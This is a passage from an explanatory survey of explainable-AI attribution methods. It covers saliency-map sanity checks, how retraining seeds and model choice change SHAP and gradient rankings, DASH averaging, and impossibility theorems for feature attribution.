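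The score-matched and penalised networks might tolerate missing pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the images given to the ordinary network. Gradients from those two networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels it could do without. This makes sense if gradients mostly describe the images, but it is strange if a gradient is supposed to explain one particular model.

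The experiment doesn't prove that density is the cause, though. The score-matching formula includes a penalty on large gradients, so both successful treatments make the network smoother, and smoothness alone could explain the improvement. The simple penalty even produced more recognisable images than score matching, although it wasn't designed to model density. The ordinary network's density model was also poor in at least one respect, since it gave higher density to photographs with random noise added than to the originals. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a good density model.

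They advise people not to interpret classifiers with logit gradients, or at least to use networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. For tests that remove pixels, they recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in a logit, which measures how typical the altered image is under the density model.

### Shifting every input by a constant

A related problem comes from how developers encode the inputs. The pixels of a greyscale image can run from 0 for black to 1 for white, or from −1 for black to 0 for white. The pictures are the same, and a network can compensate for the difference exactly. A unit in its first layer calculates w·x + b, where w is its weights and b is a constant called the bias. If every input becomes x + m, changing the bias to b − w·m gives

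w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

so every later calculation is the same as before. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, argue that a reliable attribution should then stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

Plain gradients stay the same when pixel values are shifted and the network is adjusted to give the same outputs, because the slope doesn't depend on where zero is. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives scores that do depend on it, so the shift can move all the importance from white pixels to black ones. Suppose a network has one input pixel, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1, and its output is 2x. A white pixel scores 2 × 1 = 2 and a black pixel scores 0. If black is instead encoded as −1 and white as 0, the equivalent network's output is 2x + 2, so a white pixel scores 2 × 0 = 0 and a black pixel scores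 2 × (−1) = −2.

Kindermans and colleagues found the same thing in a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy under both encodings. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data but failed when it was zero, because zero is black in one encoding and white in the other. When they used a checkerboard-shaped shift instead, Integrated Gradients failed with both baselines, and a checkerboard appeared in the attributions for a digit. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image, got the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

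For Integrated Gradients, this is a less obvious form of the familiar problem of choosing a baseline. If the developer shifts the baseline by the same m as the images, x − x′ doesn't change and neither do the scores. The baseline therefore has to represent the same picture in both encodings, which a rule like "use zero" doesn't guarantee. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which makes some methods pass the test when the shift is simple, but they warn that it doesn't work for every possible transformation.

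### Scrambling the weights

The logit shift shows how a map could change while the predictions stay the same. Earlier researchers tested the reverse case by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether the map changed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a large network for ImageNet photographs, until no trained weights were left. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

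| Method | Maps after scrambling |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The object stayed visible, but the plus and minus signs were scrambled |
| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changed |

Guided Backprop calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which gives a cleaner map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map.

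In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps again changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit's shape. An analyst who saw only the maps from these last two methods could have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

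These maps look plausible because of the image and the architecture. In methods that multiply the gradient by the input, a pixel with the value zero always scores zero, so a white digit on a black background shows up whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with a single layer of random filters, and showed that its gradient has a different pattern at edges in the image. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Readers are unlikely to notice this influence of the model prior, because they expect to find the evidence at an object's edges.

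The results for some methods have held up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomized. *Playing the network backward* (2026) again found that some methods preserve the map's structure even when the weights in every layer are random. But critics have raised several objections to the test itself.

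Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights it may be correct for the trained network, and a random network could easily produce a similar map. ImageNet photographs also tend to have one object in the centre. They designed tasks where the right answer depended on only part of the picture. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a fixed group of classes that included espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to tell useful methods apart.

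Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when a network's weights are scrambled. When they covered the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with a blurred copy, Guided Backprop was much better than plain gradients at identifying the regions that affected the prediction. Scrambling weights gives the opposite ranking. The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the usual measure of similarity between maps gives pure noise the best score, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. The second is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Some networks also have connections that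 skip layers, so scrambling a single layer hardly changes the output.

Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a check of whether the weights affect the map at all. Their second explanation doesn't cover the last stage of Adebayo and colleagues' test, where Guided Backprop maps barely changed even though every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld found that Guided Backprop does respond to training in some tasks. Together, the studies suggest that a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle is weak evidence about what the network learned.

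### Thirty thousand small networks

Comparing a trained network with a scrambled one is an extreme test, since nobody would deploy a scrambled network. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied the more realistic case of changing hyperparameters. They reason that hyperparameters affect both the prediction and the explanation. If the explanation is about the prediction, a change in hyperparameters that hardly affects one should hardly affect the other.

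Karimi and colleagues used a public collection of small image networks, with 30,000 for each of four datasets, including CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten classes. The collection's creators had chosen each network's hyperparameters independently at random. These included the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate, the type and spread of the initial weights, the strength of the regularisation and the share of the data used for training. Because the choices were random, Karimi and colleagues could treat differences between groups of networks as effects of the settings.

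For a given image, they compared networks trained with one setting, such as a particular optimiser, to networks trained with the alternatives, averaging over all the other hyperparameters. They measured how much the predictions differed between the two groups and how much the saliency maps did, then calculated the correlation between these two differences. They did this for gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

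As a point of reference, they also invented an explanation called Identity, which repeats the prediction. It is useless to a reader, but its correlation is always 1 because every change in the prediction produces exactly the same change in the explanation. The four real methods reached correlations of about 0.5 at most.

The researchers sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy. Among more accurate networks, changing a setting affected the predictions less, as one would expect when most of the networks give the right answer, but the maps varied about as much as they did among less accurate ones. For gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was higher among fairly accurate networks than among poor ones, but it fell among the most accurate 1%.

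A map and a prediction could be correlated even if the map had little to do with the prediction, because the settings affect both. Karimi and colleagues therefore shuffled the predictions among the networks and recomputed each network's map for a prediction that was not its own. Any remaining correlation had to come from the settings without passing through the prediction, so the drop in correlation roughly measured how much influence had passed through it. They describe this as an approximation, since standard methods for separating direct and indirect effects don't suit images and maps.

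By this measure, the gap between the real methods and Identity was widest for the best networks, which people would be most likely to deploy. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the settings' influence on the map did not pass through the prediction. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, so a map can evidently respond to the weights without tracking the prediction.

The choice of networks seriously limits these findings. Each network had three layers and 4,970 parameters (weights and biases), whereas networks in practical use can have billions. Even the best-performing networks on CIFAR-10, the top 1%, were right only 50% to 57% of the time. All the networks had the same architecture and random seed, so the study covers different ways of choosing the initial weights but not the variation a developer would get by running the same training program twice. Karimi and colleagues also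 set all negative scores to zero to compare the four methods. This discarded the signs, which had shown the clearest response to the weights when Adebayo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients.

### Behaviour around the input

Using Identity as the ideal also has a problem, because an explanation can properly depend on how a model behaves around an input, not only on its output there. For example, if one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, both return 1 for an applicant with both features at 1, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gradients are correct, so at least one would be wrong if they were the same.

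In Karimi and colleagues' analysis, such differences count as influence that bypasses the prediction. The hyperparameters determine the weights, and the weights determine the network's response to nearby images as well as to the original. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an image, so the output for the original image probably doesn't account for most of its map. The growing gap in accurate networks may have a similar cause. When nearly all the networks agree on the answer, their predictions vary little, so any other source of variation in the maps will lower the correlation.

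Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that people should not endorse a method based on their measure alone, and that users must decide which hyperparameters ought to affect an explanation. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the maps are unfaithful.

These results are better evidence about the expectation Hase and colleagues describe, that a score should reflect what the model learned from the data. If two networks learn from the same images and give the same answer, but their maps differ because one developer chose a higher learning rate, the data alone did not determine the maps. However, a different learning rate can lead a network to pick up different patterns that really are in the data, and the study cannot distinguish these from behaviour that no training image determined.

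### Larger networks and different seeds

More recent studies have examined parts of the question in larger networks or with varying seeds. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed in only one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used a 20-layer network for images and a smaller one with two hidden layers for tabular data. The image network was about 86% accurate on CIFAR-10, far more accurate than any in Karimi and colleagues' collection.

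The researchers compared pairs of networks that had nearly equal accuracy and gave the same answer for a case, counting how many top-scoring features they shared. They repeated this with four attribution methods, including gradients and Integrated Gradients. On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally gave the least overlap. On images, the three sources of chance differed less in their effects. Because the paired networks gave the same answer, different predicted classes can't explain the disagreement in their scores.

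Maps can also be quite stable across random seeds. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared ten versions of each of several image networks, trained from different seeds to predict people's judgments of whether images were authentic. Among versions with the same architecture, LIME's pixel scores had an average correlation of about 0.85, and Grad-CAM maps were also highly consistent. This suggests that the seed had little effect on the maps, but the agreement may partly reflect the shared architecture rather than what the networks learned. Adebayo and colleagues' results show that an architecture and an image can produce a recognisable map without any training.

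Changing several settings together may have a larger effect. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) reports that SHAP scores for a network that detects attacks on computer systems changed with the batch size, the optimiser and the split between training and test data. In one comparison, two explanations shared only one top feature. Some of the variation could reflect the data, because changing the split also changes which examples the network learns from.

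In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied vision transformers, a widely used type of image network that divides a picture into patches. They made maps by applying the network's final classification step to its internal code for each patch. People expect the patches that show an elephant to score highest for "elephant". Schaffer and colleagues counted how often the object's patches had a higher average score than the background patches.

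| Network | Images where the object outscored the background |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |

Models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, had almost completely reversed saliency maps. These were published models, so their training may have differed in other ways too. All of them classified images accurately, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the reversal. In controlled experiments with small transformers, changing only the random seed sometimes turned a normal map into a reversed one.

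Schaffer and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a transformer that is as accurate as possible. In their simplified network, a number α scales one set of weights, and other weights compensate so that the logits are the same for every α. If α is positive, the object scores higher than the background on average. If it is −1 or less, the background scores higher. As α becomes very large in either direction, the difference shrinks towards zero. The training loss is always the same, so it can't be used to select the version with the sensible map.

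This goes further than Srinivas and Fleuret's result because even the logits are the same here, but it applies to a narrower group of methods. If two networks have the same logits for every input, they also have the same gradients and, if the baselines match, the same Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Only a method that uses a network's internal codes can give different maps for the two. Schaffer and colleagues did not test gradient methods on the larger transformers. They recommend checking each model's patch maps before relying on them.

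## Why retraining can change which feature comes first

Suppose a lender buys each applicant's credit use from two credit bureaus, and the two figures always match. The data then contain the same feature twice, as x₁ and x₂. A very simple model has one weight for each column:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Because x₁ = x₂ for every borrower, the model's output for real people depends only on w₁ + w₂. Suppose a sum of 1 fits the old loans best. The two columns are identical, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore moves the sum to 1 but leaves the difference between the weights at its initial value, which the random seed determines.

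| | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.7 and −0.3 | −0.3 and 0.7 |
| Final weights | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Trained function | f = x₁ | f = x₂ |
| Output when both features are 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Attribution when both features are 1** | **(1, 0)** | **(0, 1)** |

With (0, 0) as the baseline, gradients, single removal, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with independent filling-in all give these scores. If the weights had started at 1.7 and −1.3, they would have ended at 2 and −1, so one copy of credit use would seem to raise the risk and the other to lower it. A penalty on large weights would pull the two weights together and make the scores 0.5 and 0.5. This more sensible-looking split comes from the model prior, because every split fits the data equally well.

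### Whether the explanation is at fault

There is a good case that the scores are correct and only the choice of model is arbitrary. Suppose the first bureau's system fails and x₁ arrives as 0 for everyone. The model from seed A would return 0 for every applicant, while the model from seed B would work as before. An engineer needs to know which model the lender has, and can find out from the attribution. On this view, anyone who objects to the result should take it up with the people who deployed one of many equally good models without a reason for choosing it.

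The opposing argument is that only the applicant's stated reason for refusal depends on the seed. The old loans and the applicant's record are the same for both models, and both return the same output for every real person, so this applicant would have been refused either way. The models differ only on inputs where the copies disagree. A formula that replaces one copy while keeping the other creates such an input, so removing a feature makes the score depend on the seed. If people expect a score to show what the model learned from the data, as Hase and colleagues suppose, then (1, 0) misleads them, because the preference for the first column did not come from the data.

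Both arguments seem right, because they are about different questions. The score correctly shows which column this model uses, but it is a poor guide to which column was informative in the old loans. It would be a mistake, for example, to cancel the contract with the second bureau because its figures scored 0 in a model that happened to be trained with seed A.

### An impossibility theorem

Most correlated features are not exact copies of each other, so models that rely on different ones will give somewhat different outputs for some real people. The models can still be equally accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no single ranking of features can then have all of the following properties.

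- **Faithful:** for every model, the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which requires scores to add up.)

The theorem assumes that feature j has a higher score than feature k in one model, f, and a lower score in another, f′. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The proof begins with a complete ranking, which must put one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is stable, j also comes first for f′. But k has the higher score in f′, so a faithful ranking must put k first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts k first instead, the same argument works with f.

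The proof works without completeness. A ranking that is faithful to f must put j first, and a ranking that is faithful to f′ must put k first, so no fixed ranking can be faithful to both. Completeness matters only under a looser definition, where a faithful ranking may tie two features but must not reverse their order in any model. Caraker and colleagues need this definition because their remedy relies on ties.

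The theorem is stated for rankings across a whole dataset, based on the average size of each feature's SHAP scores. But the proof doesn't depend on the averaging, so the theorem also applies to a single applicant if two models rank that applicant's features in opposite orders.

The proof is short because it assumes the main point, that equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders. This is certainly possible if the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the two columns would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model gives the two features different scores, swapping its two inputs produces a model that is just as accurate but has the scores exchanged. If the training program also treats the columns alike, both orders are equally likely, and any fixed order will be wrong for half the models.

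The gap between the two scores depends on the type of model. XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which trains each tree on the errors left by earlier trees. If the first tree happens to use x₁, it captures much of the information that x₁ and x₂ share, so using x₂ in later trees reduces the error less. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1 / (1 − ρ²) between the two scores, where ρ is the correlation between the features. The ratio is about 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. In their simulations, however, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on tree depth, so the formula gives only a rough estimate. A random forest trains its trees independently, so their different choices should largely even out within a single model.

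Caraker and colleagues also argue that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem when two features have equal effects. Their proof assumes a model that gives the two features unequal conditional scores. No such model exists for exact copies, because conditional filling-in always gives both copies the same score, as in Janzing and colleagues' example. The claim may hold for features that are correlated but not identical, but the experiments used the SHAP software's interventional mode, which they acknowledge is not a proper test of conditional scores.

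### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the seed, and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets, or 68%. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

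The survey counts a dataset if even one pair of features is unstable, and that pair could be near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with many features also have many more pairs that could be unstable. The survey therefore does not show that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, although the paper's introduction describes the result that way.

Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as an underestimate, because testing only 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is just above 10%. Testing so few models can also overstate the rate. If the true rate is 5%, three or more of the 20 will still disagree with the majority about 8% of the time, and a large dataset can have hundreds of correlated pairs.

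One dataset contains 30 measurements from 569 breast tumour samples, and several of the measurements describe size. Two of these, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 XGBoost models, their order changed 48% of the time, nearly as often as if it were random. Mean area and mean concave points also have a high correlation, 0.82, but their order changed only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. Retraining is therefore likely to change the order of two features only if they are similar in importance as well as correlated.

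Some of the instability in that dataset came from how the data was split, not from the seed. In the main experiment, each seed also produced a new division into training and test data, and 162 of the 435 pairs of features (37%) were unstable. When the researchers kept the training and test data fixed, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. They attributed the difference to the test set, because averaging over different patients can change a ranking even if the model stays the same. But the training data had also varied, so some of the difference could have come from training the models on different patients.

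If a ranking changes because the model was trained on different patients, that is much like sampling error in an opinion poll, and someone who expects the scores to reflect the data has little reason to object. The 23% is the better estimate of the variation they would object to, but it depends on the set-up. In another comparison, 67 pairs were unstable when only XGBoost's internal sampling varied, and 45 were unstable when only the training records varied.

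Caraker and colleagues also simulated a lender. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features, then trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason under at least one of the models. This result is the most relevant to the refused applicant because it concerns individual scores.

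It probably overstates how often a real notice would change. Lenders often merge related features, so an applicant whose top feature changes from salary to bonus might be told "insufficient income" both times. Salary and bonus were the most common swap, affecting 10.8% of the refused applicants. The paper doesn't report how many of the changes would remain after such merging.

Results from real loans were more reassuring. In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.5 or more, and none of these pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history, for example, had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so retraining never came close to reversing their order.

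### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH. The developer trains the same kind of model many times with different seeds, computes the SHAP scores for each, and averages the scores across models. In the example with two copies of credit use, (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5).

The number of models needed depends on how close the features are in importance. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average scores over all possible seeds, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the chance that an average over M models puts the features in the wrong order is

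Φ(−√M × Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To bring this down to 5%, √M × Δ/σ has to reach 1.645, so M has to be about 2.71 × σ²/Δ². For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which means training about 120 models.

The measured results for this pair fit that reasonably well. The order changed 44.8% of the time with single models and 29.8% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report that it never changed with averages of 50. But they trained only 50 models, so there was only one possible average of 50, and the zero probably means little.

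If two features are exactly equal in importance, Δ is 0 and the formula gives 50% however many models there are, so averaging alone never settles their order. Two averages will also almost never be identical, so reporting a tie requires an extra rule. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

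In a set of Taiwanese credit card records, six of the features were monthly bills. Averaging 25 models reduced the rate of changes to 4% for the average correlated pair, but the rate was still 16% for the bills from months five and six. Developers also have to check that different seeds produce different models, because averaging identical models has no effect. XGBoost produces the same model from every seed unless it samples rows or columns during training.

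The main drawback of averaging is that the scores no longer describe the model that made the decision. If the lender deployed f = x₁, the averaged scores of (0.5, 0.5) are wrong for that model, and an engineer who relied on them would expect a failure at the first bureau to do half as much damage as it would. By the theorem's original definition, averaging loses faithfulness as well as completeness. Caraker and colleagues recommend that people debugging a deployed model use its own scores, with a warning about instability, alongside the averages.

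Deciding what to tell an applicant is harder. Caraker and colleagues suggest a notice saying that income and the debt-to-income ratio are jointly the main risk factors. This wording is more stable than naming one factor, and it describes the old loan data more fairly. But the law requires the reasons for a particular decision, which a single model made. Caraker and colleagues call the joint wording compliant but don't establish that a lender may give reasons averaged over 24 models it never used.

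A lender could avoid the conflict by deploying the average of all 25 models. Shapley values are linear, so averaging an applicant's scores across the 25 models would give the exact scores for the deployed model. But the lender would have to run 25 models for every application, and a different set of 25 could still give slightly different scores.

Averaging over cases can also make a ranking steadier. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect image classifiers that rely on signs of a person's sex when they should be recognising something else, such as a disease. They divided each test image into regions, ranked the regions by their Grad-CAM scores, and took each region's median rank over all the images. They then compared this ranking with that of a network trained to predict sex. They report that the correlations between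 the rankings were stable across random seeds. How they divided the images also made little difference. For one network trained on photographs of faces, the correlation was 0.96 or 0.97 with all four divisions.

This evidence is about rankings over a whole test set, so the map for a single image could still change a lot. The networks also started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which makes training less random than starting from random weights.

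### Noise from SHAP's own sampling

Even without retraining, different methods often give different scores for the same model, and users may have no good way to choose between them. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) found that five methods gave systematically different explanations for the same students and models. The expert educators Swamy asked also disagreed about which explanations were trustworthy.

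Even a single method can give different results when someone runs it twice. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant whom a neural network confidently classed as a bad credit risk. In one run of SHAP, the top three features were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same model, applicant and prediction, they were savings, the status of the applicant's current account and credit history.

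Filling in missing features from all the training data is usually too slow, so the software takes a sample, often of 100 records, called the background. A different sample gives different scores. When there are many features, SHAP may also sample which combinations of features to try.

Hwang and colleagues compared this noise with the effect of retraining. In one set of runs, they trained the model with five different seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed. In the other, they kept one trained model and drew five different backgrounds. They did this for five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network. In each case, they compared all ten pairs of the five explanations.

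| Dataset | Records | Features | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | SHAP's sampling |
| ACS Income, Virginia | 45,960 | 8 | SHAP's sampling |

Some models on the smaller datasets were exceptions to the general pattern in the table. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that models trained on more data vary less from seed to seed, while the background stays at 100 records regardless of dataset size. Four datasets are too few to be sure that size is the reason. Hwang and colleagues also warn that their explainer seed did not control all of SHAP's internal randomness. This matters most for German Credit, where SHAP couldn't try every combination of the 16 features.

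Caraker and colleagues ran a similar check on the breast tumour data, which is also a small dataset. When they retrained a neural network 20 times, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. When they kept one network and changed only the background, 11% were unstable with 50 background records and 4% with 200. Retraining was again the main source of instability.

Common measures of stability can miss this problem. Many researchers use the straight-line distance between two lists of scores. To calculate it, they square the difference between each feature's two scores, add up the squares and take the square root. Suppose two runs of SHAP gave the refused applicant these scores.

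| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Late payments | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Accounts opened recently | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Length of credit history | 0.044 | 0.050 |

The distance between the two runs is less than 0.01, but the first and last features have swapped places. If the top score had fallen from 0.30 to 0.25 with the others unchanged, the distance would be 0.05 and the order would be the same. Distance measures how much the scores moved, but an applicant who receives a list of reasons sees only the order.

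Hwang and colleagues found this pattern. They compared the disagreement between runs with what random variation would produce, using one reference for distances and another for rankings. Almost no comparison exceeded the distance reference. With randomly drawn backgrounds, however, the overlap between the top three features was worse than the ranking reference in up to 24% of comparisons on ACS Income and up to 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Part of this contrast comes from a lenient distance threshold, which assumes that the absolute values of the scores add up to 0.4 for every case, so cases with small scores could hardly have exceeded it.

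Retraining could change the top feature as well as those in third and fourth place. For a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. For the same type of network on German Credit and Diabetes, it stayed the same in about 96% of runs. Rankings were generally more stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, but on Give Me Some Credit they were sometimes less stable, possibly because the scores were small and close together.

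This noise is much harder to justify than the effect of retraining, where the scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe two different models. If two runs of SHAP give different scores for the same model, and the user wanted scores based on all the training data, at least one run is inaccurate. The noise is also easier to fix, because the user can enlarge the background sample or average several runs without changing the model. For tree models, some versions of SHAP avoid the sampling altogether.

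Consistent results alone are not a good reason to choose a method. Hwang and colleagues tested a version that replaces the random sample with typical records found by clustering. Its results varied much less between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, its top three features differed from those based on the full training data by more than the reference in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. The clustered records amount to a different baseline, so the method consistently measured something slightly different.

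### Models from different families

The type of model a developer chooses can also affect the scores, and by more than the seed does. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five types of model on 24 datasets: four types of tree model and a logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum. The study compared the SHAP rankings of each pair of models on every test case where all five gave the same answer, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

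The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. The two models differed on at least one of the top three features in 76.8% of comparisons, though they had none of the three in common in only 8%.

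Thackshanaramana calls these models "prediction-equivalent", meaning only that they gave the same label. One model could put the risk of default at 51% and the other at 99%, and both would count as predicting default. The study selected the cases on which all five models agreed, on average 68% of the test data, so the models could also disagree about other people. Their agreement is much weaker than in the example of the copied feature, where the outputs were identical for every real applicant. SHAP explains a numerical output, so two models with different outputs should often have different SHAP scores.

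The paper's theory supports this reading. It explains the gap by interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Unlike a weighted sum, trees can represent interactions, so the two types of model learn different functions however much data they have, and their scores differ as a result.

Some of the gap may also come from the explanation methods. Thackshanaramana used an exact version of SHAP for the trees and a sampling version for the logistic regression, so comparisons between the two families changed both the model and the explainer. When the study used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap between the average correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's use of a weighted sum, which makes all models look more alike. That may be right, but the comparison can't rule out that the gap shrank because all the models shared an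 explainer.

A second experiment compared models trained on identical data. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.37, whereas two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that chance in training explains none of the disagreement. More likely, the seed had no effect, because the study used default settings and XGBoost ignores the seed unless it samples rows or columns. The seed does affect neural networks, and in a further comparison, pairs of them had an average correlation of only 0.55, not much higher than the 0.51 between neural networks and trees.

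A developer's choice of model can change the explanation a person receives, even when the decision stays the same. Thackshanaramana looked at 200 people in US census data whose incomes XGBoost and logistic regression classified identically. The main features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would probably investigate the logistic regression and pass XGBoost. But the relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost could have been using sex as well.

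## What can be concluded about a model from its scores

Suppose the lender has settled on one model, so retraining is no longer an issue, and has computed its scores exactly. People can still be wrong to conclude from these scores that raising a feature with a positive score will raise the output, that a feature with a score of zero doesn't matter, or that the model relies on something it should ignore.

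The four models below, each with one feature, show how. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and every model outputs 0 at the baseline.

| Model | Output between 0 and 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | Rises to 0.6 at 0.5, then falls to 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| C | Rises to 0.3 at 0.5, then stays flat | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | Rises to 0.3 at 0.5, then falls to 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

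With only one feature, the completeness axiom requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and every other complete method therefore give A, B and C the same score, 0.3. If each line continues in the same direction just past 1, a small increase in the feature raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. D's output falls as steeply as B's, but D's score is 0.

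The score of 0.3 correctly describes the whole move from 0 to 1, but not the smaller moves that an applicant can usually make. Some of the people interviewed for *Explanation Navigator* tried to predict the effects of these smaller moves from the sign of a score.

### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every method that satisfies both the completeness and linearity axioms, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

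They treat the reader's problem as a hypothesis test. The reader wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves by up to some distance δ from its current value. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The reader sees only the scores, and uses any rule they like to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

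- **Specificity** is the probability that the reader keeps the first hypothesis when it is true.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the reader rejects it when the alternative is true.

Both are worst cases, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and one who always rejects gets 0 and 1. However someone guesses, the two numbers add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule for reading complete and linear scores can do better:

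specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and that the baseline sometimes falls further than δ from that value. If the baseline is the training data, a single record outside that distance is enough. The second is that the class of models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight lines further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't, and most methods describe linear models correctly.

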